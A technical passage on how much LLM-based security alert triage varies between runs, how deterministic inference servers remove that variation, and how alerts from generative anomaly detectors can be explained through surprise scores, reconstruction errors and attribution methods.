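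Results can also vary at an earlier stage, when a model writes a search. In *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs*, Luo, Piet and Wagner (2026) had models, mainly Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, turn analysts' questions into programs that search raw logs. They ran simple questions about three kinds of log five times each, using several versions of the prompt, for a total of 1,438 measurements. They scored the results with F1, which penalizes both missed entries and wrongly included ones, and ranges from 0 for a complete failure to 1 for a perfect result.

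Most questions got the same score in every run, and the median standard deviation was zero, but about 5% swung between 1 and 0. Luo and colleagues put a question in this group if its standard deviation was above 0.4, which can result from a single failure in five runs. Five runs will miss many questions that fail only occasionally, and the test left out the harder questions, which require combining several log entries. The 5% figure is therefore more likely to be too low than too high for real investigations.

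These failures are hard to notice because the program can run without an error and still return the wrong entries. Empty results are especially dangerous because four of the five agent designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts when their searches found no records. If a query fails this way one time in five, the agent could therefore dismiss a real attack one time in five or six, even if the model interpreted every search result the same way.

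Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) tested something closer to a SOC's whole task in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*. They gave four small models the same alert, which said only "Suspicious behaviour". Each model then investigated two 30-minute sets of logs 100 times each, one from an attack on a web server and the other from a quiet period on the same server. With models this small, 100 runs cost less than $10 per model through a provider's interface, or took under an hour on a single graphics card. But even 100 matching verdicts would put the chance of a different one below about 3% only for that alert. With just two sets of logs, the experiment can't show how often verdicts would change across a SOC's alerts.

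Larger and newer models are not always more stable. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 on ten small JavaScript projects, five times in each of five configurations, and compared the results with those of a conventional scanner from Snyk, the security company that carried out the study. Of the 158 distinct model findings that matched the scanner's, 134 appeared in all five runs, while 80 of the 161 unmatched findings appeared only once. Opus 4.6 at its medium setting produced five unmatched findings, all of which appeared more than once. Opus 4.7 at its maximum setting cost more than five times as much and produced 36, nearly half of which appeared only once.

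Snyk has a commercial interest in this contrast, and the counting rules exaggerate it. A model's finding counted as matching the scanner's if it named the right type of vulnerability, even in the wrong file. An extra finding counted as repeated between runs only if the file and line matched too, so a report that moved by one line between two runs was counted as two one-off findings.

*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) also found that no model gave consistent results across three runs, although a Gemini model came close. These studies cover models a generation or more behind GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so a SOC that uses the newest models needs to run its own test.

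### How much a temperature of zero helps

Yagubyan asked two OpenAI models to choose the better of two answers to each of 29 questions. This resembles choosing between "benign" and "malicious", although the questions were not about security. At a temperature of 1, with 50 runs per question, GPT-4o-mini chose differently from its most common choice in 13.3% of runs on average. At a temperature of 0, with ten runs per question, the average fell to 2.8%. GPT-4.1-mini's average fell less, from 13.9% to 7.9%, and its choices on one question were still evenly split at a temperature of 0.

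Both are small models, from July 2024 and April 2025, and were already old by late 2026. The answers were also deliberately close in quality, so clear-cut alerts should produce fewer changes. A more serious problem is that the experiment shuffled the order of the answers, so the input wasn't quite the same in every run, and GPT-4o-mini tended to choose whichever answer came first. Yagubyan attributes the changes that remained at temperature zero to the provider's servers, but the shuffling may have caused some of them. A SOC can separate the two effects by keeping the order of the evidence fixed in one test and changing it in another.

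### Averages hide the unstable alerts

In the same experiment, the average minority share, 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, described few of the questions well. The median question had a minority share of only 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini. Each model gave the same answer in all 50 runs on eight or more questions, but departed from its usual answer over 20% of the time on eight others.

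The same average flip rate can call for different action. A two-run flip rate of 5% could mean that every alert has a 2.6% chance of getting the less likely verdict, or that nine alerts in ten never change and the tenth is equally likely to get either verdict. In the second case, the SOC can send the unstable alerts to a person if it can identify them. A majority vote would help much less. For the PowerShell alert that split 55 to 45, even a vote of 11 runs would return the less likely verdict 37% of the time. Yagubyan similarly found that 11 runs were enough, on average, to match the majority of all 50 with 95% probability, but that 50 were too few for the hardest questions.

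Accuracy can be an even worse guide to how often answers change. Pinhanez and colleagues asked open models the same multiple-choice questions ten times and called a model consistent on a question if at least nine answers matched. At a temperature of 1, Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, scored 42.8% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points between runs, yet it was consistent on only 11% of the questions. From one run to the next, about as many answers changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so the score barely changed.

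Several security studies report only totals of this kind. In March 2025, Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma published an early attempt to measure consistency, *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*. Using 350 reports about hacking groups, they asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 the same questions ten times, at a temperature of zero and with a fixed seed. The intervals around the models' average scores were at most 0.02 wide when the models extracted facts from the reports, and at most 0.06 wide when they described the hacking groups partly from memory. These intervals show that the scores weren't perfectly repeatable, but not how many individual answers changed.

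The same limitation affects *SOCpilot* (2026), which tested whether models' responses to 200 security incidents followed company policy. Over three reruns, the share of incidents with a violation stayed between 87.0% and 87.5%. The results for individual incidents may have barely changed between reruns, or many may have changed in ways that cancelled out.

The problem is worst when the important verdict is rare. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a scanner that uses fixed rules to find suspicious places in code, then asks a model whether each is vulnerable. In ten identical scans of Pillow, a Python image library, GPT-5-mini judged the same 8,115 places. It returned the same verdict all ten times for 93.1% of them, and each scan reported between 125 and 147 findings. By both measures, the system looks fairly stable.

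But the ten scans reported 243 different findings between them, and only 56 (23%) appeared in every scan. Most of the places were harmless, and the model cleared them every time, which pushed up the overall agreement. A SOC's alerts are also mostly harmless, so it should calculate a separate flip rate for alerts that the model judged malicious in at least one run.

The Pillow scans also show that verdicts may not change independently. The places that flipped between "vulnerable" and "false positive" were in only 153 of the 1,345 batches that the scanner sent to the model, and places in the same batch tended to flip together. If a SOC puts several alerts into one request, 500 alerts may provide much less evidence than 500 independent ones, so the SOC should calculate its margin of error from the number of requests.

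### What token probabilities reveal

If the model's interface returns token probabilities, one run can be enough to reveal a near-tie like the 55 to 45 split in the earlier PowerShell alert. Interfaces usually report the natural logarithm of the probability, which would be −0.60 for "benign" and −0.80 for "malicious". Raising e to these powers gives 0.55 and 0.45. To estimate this split to within ten percentage points from the verdicts alone, the SOC would need about 100 runs at a temperature of 1.

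*Beyond Reproducibility* suggests using a single run in this way to estimate how sensitive an output is to rounding. Across 50 repeated runs, about 90% of the token probabilities it examined hardly moved, and only about 1% shifted by as much as five percentage points. A shift of that size could reverse a verdict at 0.52 but not one at 0.95. The suggestion is plausible, but the experiments covered small open models on single GPUs, and the paper did not test how well one run predicts whether a verdict will change.

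If a label consists of several tokens, the SOC has to multiply their probabilities. The probabilities also describe only the last step, when the rationale may already have determined the verdict. Asking for the verdict first avoids this, but the model then has to give it without writing out its reasoning. The SOC can also run the whole investigation several times and average the probabilities.

A high probability also doesn't mean the verdict is likely to be right. Mezzi and colleagues compared GPT-4o's token probabilities with how often its answers were correct, using expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. A model that is 90% confident and right 65% of the time has an error of 0.25. GPT-4o's error was 0.25 when it identified attack campaigns and 0.28 when it identified the vulnerabilities that attackers had used. Token probabilities are therefore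 better for finding unstable verdicts than for deciding which stable ones to trust.

Many interfaces, including GPT-6 Astra's, don't provide these numbers. Mezzi and colleagues could obtain them for only one of the three models, GPT-4o. Without them, a SOC has to run the model repeatedly, which may not reveal a near-tie if the model only runs at a temperature of zero. In that case, rewording the prompt is a more useful test.

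### A stable verdict can be wrong every time

Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model tested by Pinhanez and colleagues, was consistent on 98% of the questions at a temperature of 0.3. It was also consistently wrong on 18% of them. If a SOC escalated only the alerts whose verdicts changed, it would miss nearly all of this model's mistakes.

In one of Tal and colleagues' test projects, a function appeared to send a user's input to a database, which would allow an attack called SQL injection. The function only wrote the text to a log and returned an empty list, but the Claude models reported SQL injection there in 25 of 25 runs. In another project, they also reported SQL injection in 25 of 25 runs. Snyk's scanner had found nothing there, but the models were probably right. The two reports were equally stable, so only someone who read the code could tell which was correct.

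A SOC therefore also needs to run its test on some alerts with known answers and count how often the model dismisses each real attack. An attack alert that the model labels benign in all 20 runs has a flip rate of zero, but it is a more serious failure than one labeled benign in ten of them. This test still covers only the cases that reach the model. The version of Pillow in the ten scans contained 21 vulnerabilities that its developers later disclosed and fixed. The scanner's rules passed only five of them to the model, which reported four at least once across the ten scans and typically one per scan. More runs could help with those five but not with the other 16, which the model never received.

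## Making the output repeatable

Once a SOC knows how often its verdicts change, it can try to remove the causes. Some fixes take one line of configuration, while the most thorough one changes how the server does arithmetic.

### Options that don't need a new server

Lowering the temperature is the easiest method, but many current models don't allow it. In models that do, setting it to zero removes the randomness from sampling but not the other sources of variation.

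The SOC can also pin the model version, which stops the provider from substituting a different model under the same name. A pinned version lasts only as long as the provider runs it. OpenAI announced shutdown dates in July and August 2026 for several GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.3 models, and AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* guarantees the model's availability only until September 1, 2027. After a shutdown, the SOC can't rerun an old verdict, even if it recorded every setting. It can avoid this problem by using a downloaded model.

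A SOC can also cache answers, storing each verdict with the exact input that produced it and returning that verdict when the same input comes back. Repeated inputs then get the same verdict, whatever caused the variation. But the stored verdict is still a single random draw. If the model calls an alert "benign" 55% of the time and "malicious" 45% of the time, the cache has a 45% chance of keeping the less likely verdict. The cache also rarely helps with new alerts, which differ at least in their timestamps. The SOC could ignore the time when it compares inputs, but then a "benign" verdict from last week's software rollout might close tonight's alert, when no rollout is under way.

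Voting over several runs reduces the effect of chance on new alerts too, though much less when the runs are almost evenly split. If each run returns the less likely verdict 27% of the time, a majority vote of 11 runs returns it only about 5% of the time. For the alert that splits 55 to 45, reaching the same 5% would take about 270 runs. Voting also can't correct a mistake that most runs share.

### Fixing the order of addition

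Unlike the options above, a deterministic serving mode removes the effect of server load at its source. It requires control of the server, so only a provider or a SOC that runs its own model can use it. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab published a set of GPU programs, called batch-invariant kernels, for this purpose. Most steps in a language model handle each number separately and need no change. The exceptions are normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, which add up long lists of numbers.

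Normalisation rescales the numbers that represent each token, using the sum of their squares. When a batch is small, a batch-invariant kernel can keep each sum on one GPU core instead of splitting it between cores, and leave the other cores idle. This wastes some capacity, but a small batch finishes quickly anyway.

In matrix multiplication, every number in the result is a long sum of products. Ordinary software picks a kernel to suit the batch size, while the batch-invariant version uses one configuration for every size. This made Thinking Machines Lab's matrix multiplication about 20% slower, and the slowdown was greater for very small batches.

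Attention is the hardest of the three. In this step, the model combines information from all the earlier tokens. The server stores results for them in the KV cache and adds up a contribution from each position. While the model is writing one token at a time, the cores have little other work to share, so splitting this sum between them matters for speed.

Suppose the cache holds 1,000 positions and an ordinary kernel splits them evenly across four cores, 250 to each. If the server is busier and the kernel uses only two cores, each gets 500, and the partial totals round differently. A batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of the blocks instead of their number, so it always uses three blocks of 256 positions and one of 232. The server may process these blocks at the same time when it is quiet or one after another when it is busy, but it always adds the same numbers within each block and combines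 the totals in the same order.

The kernel must also divide the positions into the same blocks whether or not some of them are cached. With blocks of 32, a request with 80 cached positions and 48 new ones needs three blocks for the first group and two for the second. The same 128 positions without a cache fit into four blocks, so the sum comes out differently. Thinking Machines Lab solved this by writing the new positions into the cache before the addition starts, which produces the same four blocks in both cases.

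The first implementation was slow. In a test on one GPU, Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, wrote 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. This took 26 seconds with the default settings of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with an improved attention kernel took 42, still 62% longer than the default.

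### How well the ready-made modes work

vLLM and SGLang, another open-source program of the same kind, both now have a deterministic mode that an operator can switch on. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, which announced SGLang's mode in September 2025, reports that it took 34% longer than normal on average with the two faster attention kernels. In sets of 50 trials, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, and the deterministic mode always produced one. Because of the lower speed, LMSYS recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

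vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes vLLM's mode as a beta version and lists the models on which its developers have tested it. An operator should take this list seriously, because success with one model says little about another. Yang, In and Zhang (2025), in *Batch-invariance*, tried an early version of the code with small models on two consumer graphics cards. None of the models turned out to be batch-invariant, and one gave 632 different answers to the same request in a single test. vLLM's official release did not support such cards at the time. Even so, Yang and colleagues had reason to complain that developers were declaring success after testing one model on one machine.

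In September 2026, Qin, Du and colleagues tested vLLM's and SGLang's deterministic modes more systematically in *Vosti*. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, small open models from Meta and Google, and ran each mode with two attention kernels, FlashAttention 3 and one written in the Triton language. Between the two runs in each pair, they changed something that should not affect the result, then checked whether the logits still matched to the last bit.

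On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode matched in all 784 comparisons with either kernel. SGLang's mode also matched every time with FlashAttention 3, but not with Triton. On Gemma 3 4B, all four configurations showed mismatches in every category:

| What changed between the runs (Gemma 3 4B) | vLLM, FlashAttention 3 | vLLM, Triton | SGLang, FlashAttention 3 | SGLang, Triton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other requests in the batch | 193 of 296 matched | 242 of 296 | 206 of 296 | 256 of 296 |
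| The size of the pieces in which the server read a long prompt | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 70 of 90 | 70 of 90 |
| Whether the server processed a token while writing it or while reading it back | 5 of 384 | 192 of 384 | 5 of 384 | 3 of 384 |
| Whether the server reused stored results from an earlier request | 11 of 14 | 13 of 14 | 10 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

Qin and colleagues traced some of these mismatches to the layers in Gemma 3 that attend only to a limited window of recent tokens. FlashAttention 3 uses the length of the longest request in the batch to determine whether it needs to enforce this window, and the result changes how it divides up the sum. One user's long document can therefore change the rounding in another user's request.

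Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the mismatches are not necessarily bugs. vLLM's developers list Gemma 2 among their tested models but not Gemma 3, the model used here. A different logit does not always change the verdict, and the test did not count how often the chosen token changed. Still, the results show that an operator can turn on a "deterministic" mode and get varying logits without any warning.

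The third row of the table is especially relevant to a SOC that wants to replay a decision. When an agent investigates an alert, the server processes the agent's words one at a time as the agent writes them. If an auditor sends the saved transcript back to obtain the verdict again, the server processes those words all at once. On a server that fails this comparison, the second verdict may be computed from slightly different logits, even if the machine and the text are the same.

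### Vosti's definition and proof

Qin and colleagues built a server, also called Vosti, and began by defining what it should guarantee. They call a system deterministic if two requests with the same prompt and the same starting state for random choices always get exactly the same logits and tokens, over the length that both answers have reached. The model, hardware and software set-up must stay the same.

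To meet this definition, Vosti chooses its kernels according to the model and the GPU, never the current load. It reuses stored results only if every earlier token is identical. Two computer-checked proofs cover the two places where variation could enter. The first shows that scheduling and caching never change the numbers a request depends on. The second shows that each kernel performs the same operations in the same order for a given request, whatever else is in the batch. Both proofs assume that the compiler and the GPU work as expected, so testing is still necessary. Vosti's results matched in all 5,488 comparisons, across seven Llama and Gemma models.

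The definition leaves out much that a SOC cares about. It doesn't require the answers to be correct. Qin and colleagues point out that a server would satisfy it by returning zero for every logit and the same token every time. It also doesn't require the server to finish an answer, and it guarantees nothing if the operator changes the GPU type, number format or compiler version. It covers only identical prompts, so the guarantee no longer applies if an agent's search returns one extra log entry on the second run.

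### Cheaper ways to get the same result

Two other systems from 2026 avoid most batch-invariant kernels. Both rely on most ordinary kernels adding in the same order for a given batch size, regardless of a request's position in the batch. A server that controls the batch size can therefore keep its fast kernels.

*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) lets the server generate text at full speed and checks the result afterwards. After every 64 tokens or so, the system runs the new tokens through the model again in a batch of fixed size. If the two versions match, the server releases the tokens to the user. If they differ, it keeps the tokens before the first difference, takes the next token from the check, and generates the rest again. Checking is much faster than generating because the model can process many known tokens at once.

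LLM-42's main advantage is that the server checks only the requests marked as needing determinism. A SOC could request determinism for verdicts but not for draft reports. In SGLang's deterministic mode, every request has to use the slower kernels. When Gond and colleagues added one request that needed determinism to ten that didn't, the server's total output in that mode was 56% lower than in normal mode. With LLM-42, it was only about 2% lower. However, the LLM-42 prototype can't reuse stored results between the steps of a conversation, so an agent would have to process its whole investigation again at every step.

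*CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes CoRun, a system that fixes the batch size in advance. CoRun processes each prompt alone, then fills every batch with dummy entries up to the set size while the model writes. If the server has room for 256 requests, it does the arithmetic for 256 even when only 40 are active. This suits a SOC that wants to rerun a month of alerts overnight, but it suits live triage on a quiet night much less, because most of the computation would go into dummy entries. With a single active request and a batch size above 64, CoRun was slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode.

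The experimental evidence that CoRun is deterministic is fairly thin. Zhao and colleagues ran 32 prompts on each of three large models and generated at most eight tokens per prompt. In the experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, the first difference appeared only at the 103rd token. Zhao and colleagues did compare token probabilities exactly, which can expose differences too small to change a word, and they also give a mathematical argument. But a test of eight tokens is weak evidence about an investigation that runs to thousands.

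Zhao and colleagues also tested LLM-42 and found it slower than both CoRun and vLLM's batch-invariant mode when every request needed determinism. It discarded 18% of the tokens it generated with Qwen3-8B and 45% with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which sends each token through only a few of its "expert" subnetworks. A small rounding difference can change which experts the model uses, so the higher figure is plausible. Gond and colleagues had reported at most 11% in bulk tests, using a small Llama model without experts. Each team has an interest in its own system, but they agree that LLM-42 works best when few requests need determinism.

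Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) work for Eigen Labs, and their paper *EigenAI* describes the company's commercial platform of the same name. The platform fixes the GPU model, the driver and the software version, and uses kernels that always add in the same order. It also issues a signed receipt for each answer, so that someone else can rerun the request and compare the results. The outputs matched in all 10,000 test runs on Nvidia's H100 GPUs. None matched between an H100 and an older A100, but a match required identical logits and the differences were only about 0.0000001.

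Alves and colleagues report a slowdown of 1.8%, but they compared their kernels with Nvidia's standard math library in batches of eight, not with vLLM or SGLang. EigenAI's receipts also don't yet cover calls to outside tools. A SOC would have to save its agent's search results separately, or a rerun could differ from the original starting at the first log search.

The reported costs show where each approach works, but they don't provide a ranking, because the models, GPUs and comparisons differ.

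| System | How it keeps the result fixed | Reported cost | Least suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang's deterministic mode | Batch-invariant kernels | 34% longer than normal mode on average | Servers where few requests need determinism |
| LLM-42 | Checks tokens and redoes those that differ | 911 tokens per second instead of 931 when one request in 11 needs determinism | Servers where most requests need it |
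| CoRun | Pads batches to a fixed size | 32.6 milliseconds per step for 32 requests, against 19.4 normally and 88.4 in vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Servers with few requests at a time |
| EigenAI | Fixes the GPU model, software and kernels | 1.8% longer than with Nvidia's standard library | Sites with several types of GPU |
| Vosti | Uses fixed kernels and proves that load can't affect the result | Agent-style sessions 1.14 to 2.20 times as fast as in vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but slower than in SGLang's | Models that need more than one GPU |

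### A repeatable verdict still needs an explanation

Making a system deterministic does not by itself make it explainable. Alves and colleagues say that auditors may need to know "what was executed, under which model/environment, and why?" An auditor can answer the first two parts with an exact rerun. If the output matches the record, the auditor has strong evidence that this model produced this verdict from this input and that nobody edited it afterwards. But the auditor can't learn from the rerun why the model produced that verdict.

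Determinism makes it easier to look for the reason behind a verdict. Suppose an analyst removes the change-register entry from the input for the 02:10 alert, and the verdict changes from "benign" to "malicious". If the system is deterministic, removing the entry must have caused the change, because nothing else changed. If the system samples its answers, the analyst has to compare how often each verdict appears with and without the entry. If removing the entry lowers the probability of "benign" from 75% to 55%, the analyst would need nearly 90 runs of each version of the input for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

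Even on a deterministic system, two runs don't show that the model used the entry sensibly. If "benign" leads by a tiny margin, almost any edit could reverse the verdict, even an extra log line about a printer restarting. In tests by Liu and colleagues, rewording the prompt was enough to change some verdicts. The analyst should also try a few edits that ought to make no difference. If these change the verdict too, the result of removing the change-register entry means little.

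An exact rerun also reproduces every mistake, including an unfounded claim in the rationale about an approved software rollout. An auditor might mistake the repetition for confirmation, but it adds no evidence that the rollout existed or that the agent knew about it.

### The case for keeping some disagreement

One argument against removing the variation is that disagreement between runs can be a useful warning. Rounding differences can change which token the model picks only when two candidates are nearly tied, so the eight answers that were first to diverge from the rest in Thinking Machines Lab's Richard Feynman experiment revealed a near-tie. Batch-invariant kernels hid it by making all the answers identical.

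Near-ties matter more when the model is choosing a verdict. If the model splits 55 to 45 on an alert at a temperature of 1, five sampled runs will include both verdicts 93% of the time, and the SOC can pass the alert to a person. A deterministic server at a temperature of zero returns the same verdict every time, so repeated runs don't reveal the near-tie. LLM-42 makes determinism optional partly because Gond and colleagues accept that it is sometimes undesirable, although they are mainly thinking of creative work.

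A SOC that runs its own model can sample several verdicts per alert without giving up repeatability. The deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang accept a seed with each request, even at temperatures above zero, so the SOC can run every alert with the same five seeds at a temperature of 1. The five verdicts may disagree with each other, but each one is exactly repeatable if the model and set-up pass the tests above. The SOC should choose the seeds before it sees any alerts. Otherwise, someone could try different seeds until the model returned a convenient verdict, and an exact rerun would appear to confirm it.

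A SOC that uses a commercial service usually can't reproduce an output exactly. It can still sample several answers, but it has to save them because it may not be able to generate them again. If a SOC has to choose between sampling several answers and exact reruns, sampling is probably more useful during triage, where a wrongly closed alert may not be reviewed again. Exact reruns are more useful later, when someone investigates a particular decision.

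## Explaining an alert that a generative detector raises

In the examples so far, a fixed rule raised the alert and a language model judged it. A generative detector learns what normal activity looks like and raises the alert itself. An analyst can read the condition that matched in a Sigma rule, but a generative detector gives only a score above a threshold, with no written rationale.

### How a poor fit becomes an alert

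Many log detectors work like small language models. Software replaces each log entry with a code for its type, and the model learns which types usually occur together. *LogCDM* (2026) describes two well-known examples. DeepLog, from 2017, predicts the next event from the ones before it, while LogBERT, from 2021, hides some events and predicts them from the rest. *LogLLaMA* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2, a general-purpose language model from Meta, to predict the next event in normal logs.

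If such a model gives an event a probability of p, the event's surprise in bits is

surprise = −log₂(p)

Each halving of an event's probability adds one bit to its surprise. Suppose a laptop's log shows a login, the start of the rollout tool and an encoded PowerShell command, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.001. Their surprises are 1.0, 1.3 and 10.0 bits, so the PowerShell command supplies 81% of the total.

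*ADALog* (2025) averages the surprise of the hidden events and raises an alert if the average exceeds a threshold. For these three events the average is 4.1 bits, so a threshold of 3 bits would produce an alert. But if the same PowerShell command followed 50 ordinary events of 1 bit each, the average would be only 1.2 bits, and the detector would not raise an alert.

The score reflects only the model's estimate of how improbable the command was in this place. An approved rollout and an attack would both get 10 bits if they left the same log entries. A score of 10 bits also does not guarantee that normal logs contain such an event once in 1,000 times, because the scores from DeepLog, LogBERT and similar models have no statistical meaning, as *LogCDM* points out.

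For numerical data, such as packet counts, detectors more often reconstruct the input. An autoencoder is a neural network that squeezes its input through a narrow middle layer and then rebuilds it. After training on normal traffic, it should rebuild normal traffic well and unusual traffic badly. The score is the reconstruction error, usually the sum (or average) of the squared differences between each input feature x_i and its rebuilt value r_i:

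S = Σ_i (x_i − r_i)²

*Kitsune* (2018) uses a group of autoencoders to watch network traffic and can run on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer. Other generative models can replace the autoencoder. A variational autoencoder turns the input into a range of possible codes and draws one at random. An adversarial network trains a generator against a second network that learns to distinguish generated data from real data. A diffusion model learns to remove noise and uses this to rebuild the input. The last step often stays the same. The detector in *Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection using DiffGAN Model* (2025) combines adversarial and diffusion training but still compares a squared error with a threshold.

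The threshold determines how many false alarms the SOC gets. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, set theirs so that 99.95% of readings from normal operation fell below it. At one reading per second, about 43 normal readings a day would still exceed it. *Anomaly Detection in IEC-61850 GOOSE Networks* (2026) advises operators to recalibrate the threshold on their own normal traffic before deploying a detector.

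A low reconstruction error doesn't prove the activity was normal. Suppose the numbers of bytes and packets a laptop sends always rise and fall together, and measure both in standard deviations from their averages. A simple autoencoder can store the two numbers as one, their mean, and rebuild both from it. If an attacker copies out so much data that both numbers are 100 standard deviations above average, the autoencoder stores 100 and rebuilds both exactly, so the error is zero. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) demonstrates failures on tabular data and real images and warns that they are not just rare edge cases.

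### Where randomness enters

Most of the randomness comes from training. The network's weights start at random values, the training examples arrive in random order, and a common technique called dropout switches off random parts of the network at each step. Once training ends, an ordinary autoencoder gives the same input the same score, apart from rounding, until someone retrains it. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) reports that for all but one of the detectors it tested, training runs on GPUs could differ even with the same random seed.

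Two copies of a detector that differ only in their seeds can score the PowerShell command differently. If the training data contained no such command, they do little to determine the probability each copy assigns to it. One copy might give it a probability of 0.001, or 10 bits of surprisal, and the other 0.01, or 6.6 bits. If the SOC raises an alert for any event above 8 bits, only the first copy will flag the command.

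Two detectors with similar accuracy can still disagree about individual attacks, as can repeated runs of a language model. If each detector catches 80 of the same 100 attacks, they may have only 60 catches in common and disagree on the other 40.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, measured this for ordinary classifiers by training 100 models in each of several set-ups. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, accuracy was about 86%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point or less. Yet for up to about half of the images, at least two models of similar accuracy disagreed. As with a flip rate over many runs, a single differing model is enough to count an image as disputed.

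Evidence on detectors is more mixed. *Unveiling the Flaws* (2024) trained detectors with 25 seeds on SWaT, a dataset recorded at a water-treatment plant under attack, and judged the results too variable to rely on. *Mitigating the reconstruction-detection trade-off in VAE-based unsupervised anomaly detection* (2026) found a variational autoencoder for medical images "highly unstable" across 30 seeds. But in *Likelihood-Based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in CMS Dijet Events* (2026), a different kind of generative model ranked unusual particle collisions in nearly the same order whatever the seed. A SOC can check how much its own detector varies by training it several times and comparing the alerts.

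Some detectors also make random draws each time they score an event, so the same input can get a different score on a second run. A variational autoencoder may draw a new code, and the diffusion detector in *Research on Anomaly Detection Methods Based on Diffusion Models* (2025) starts from random noise and adds more at each step. Results can also vary when a detector hides events at random. If it hides one of the three events in the laptop's log, it hides the PowerShell command only a third of the time, and two runs would disagree about the alert 44% of the time.

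*Retrieval Augmented Deep Anomaly Detection for Tabular Data* (2024) compared fixed and random choices of what to hide, using a single trained model. The model's average F1 score was 76.6 out of 100 with a fixed choice and 65.4 with a random one. The operator can therefore remove this source of variation by fixing the choice, and may also get a better detector.

### Listing the surprise of each event

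For a sequence model, the simplest explanation of an alert is a list of surprise values. In the laptop's log, the list correctly points to the PowerShell command, and the values add up exactly to the total. But the list shows where the model's prediction failed, which may not be where the problem began.

*DeepAID* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes an example from a storage system's logs in which DeepLog assigned a low probability to a routine message about receiving a block of data. The paper's explanation tool instead located the problem five events earlier, where the system had updated its map of stored blocks. The anomaly was probably that no block operation preceded this update, though Han and colleagues say an expert would have to confirm it. An analyst who looked only at the low-probability message would have investigated the wrong event.

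Some log detectors offer attention weights instead, which show how heavily the network drew on each event. *Walk the Talk* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the event with the highest weight was the root cause of a fault. Averaged over four detectors, this was true in only 13.7% of cases on logs from the Thunderbird supercomputer, and in about 38% and 48% on two other sets of logs. The study covered system faults rather than attacks, and its detectors were not generative, but it gives little reason to treat attention weights as an explanation.

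### Listing the error of each feature

An autoencoder's score also splits into parts, one for each feature. These parts can mislead because the network rebuilds every feature from the same compressed code. Suppose the byte count in the earlier example is 10 standard deviations above average, while the packet count is average. The autoencoder stores the mean of the two values, 5, and rebuilds both features as 5. Each is off by 5, for a squared error of 25, so the packet count accounts for half the score even though it is average.

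Fung and colleagues tested how often the feature with the largest prediction error is the one an attacker changed. They used 156 manipulations of sensors and controls in two real water systems and a simulated chemical plant, where the records show which feature was manipulated. Their detectors predicted each reading from earlier ones and raised an alert when the total error was too high. With three kinds of neural network, the manipulated feature had the largest error in 24% to 39% of detected cases and was among the top ten in 66% to 72%. An earlier study had reported success for eight of ten attacks, but its data contained 32 attacks.

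Alerts are hard to explain partly because they can come some time after an attack begins. In one attack on the water-treatment plant, the manipulated sensor's own error was too small to raise an alert. The alert came more than 100 seconds later, after the rest of the plant had reacted and many other readings had drifted. An intruder's first step in a company network may also look ordinary, and the alert may come only when the intruder starts copying files.

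### Gradients and Shapley values

More elaborate attribution methods measure how the score changes with the input. A gradient measures how much the score would change if one feature changed very slightly. Integrated gradients add up each feature's effect along a straight line from a reference input, called the baseline, to the actual input.

Shapley values come from game theory. One version starts with a baseline input and replaces its features with the actual ones, one at a time, in every possible order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that feature is replaced. With 20 features there are over a million combinations to score, so tools such as SHAP usually estimate the values from a sample. LIME, another popular tool, makes altered copies of the input and fits a linear model to their scores. Both tools can give different explanations on a second run unless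 the random seed is fixed.

Even without sampling, the answers depend on the method and the baseline. In the simple autoencoder, the rebuilt value is always the mean of the two features, so the score is (bytes − packets)²/2. For an input of 10 and 0, the score is 50, and the methods divide it as follows:

| Method | Bytes | Packets |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error of each feature | 25 | 25 |
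| Gradient (the effect of a small increase, not a share of the score) | 10 | −10 |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley values, starting from an average connection (0 and 0) | 50 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley values, starting from a busy connection (10 and 10) | 0 | 50 |

All four rows are mathematically correct. Both baselines are normal traffic, but the alert is attributed entirely to the bytes with one and entirely to the packets with the other, so an attribution is incomplete without its baseline.

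Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025), in *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, studied Shapley values for a score based on log-probability. They proved that if the inputs are independent, testing an input's Shapley value gives the same result as testing its own surprise, which takes far less computation. They then simulated two sensors with a correlation of 0.8 and attacked only one. As the attack grew, the chance that the Shapley test also flagged the untouched sensor approached 100%, because that sensor's reading no longer fit the attacked one's. Even if the untouched sensor reads exactly its average, their formula gives it 32% of the responsibility in a large attack. The attacked sensor still ranks first, so a ranking would be safer here than a list of everything above a threshold.

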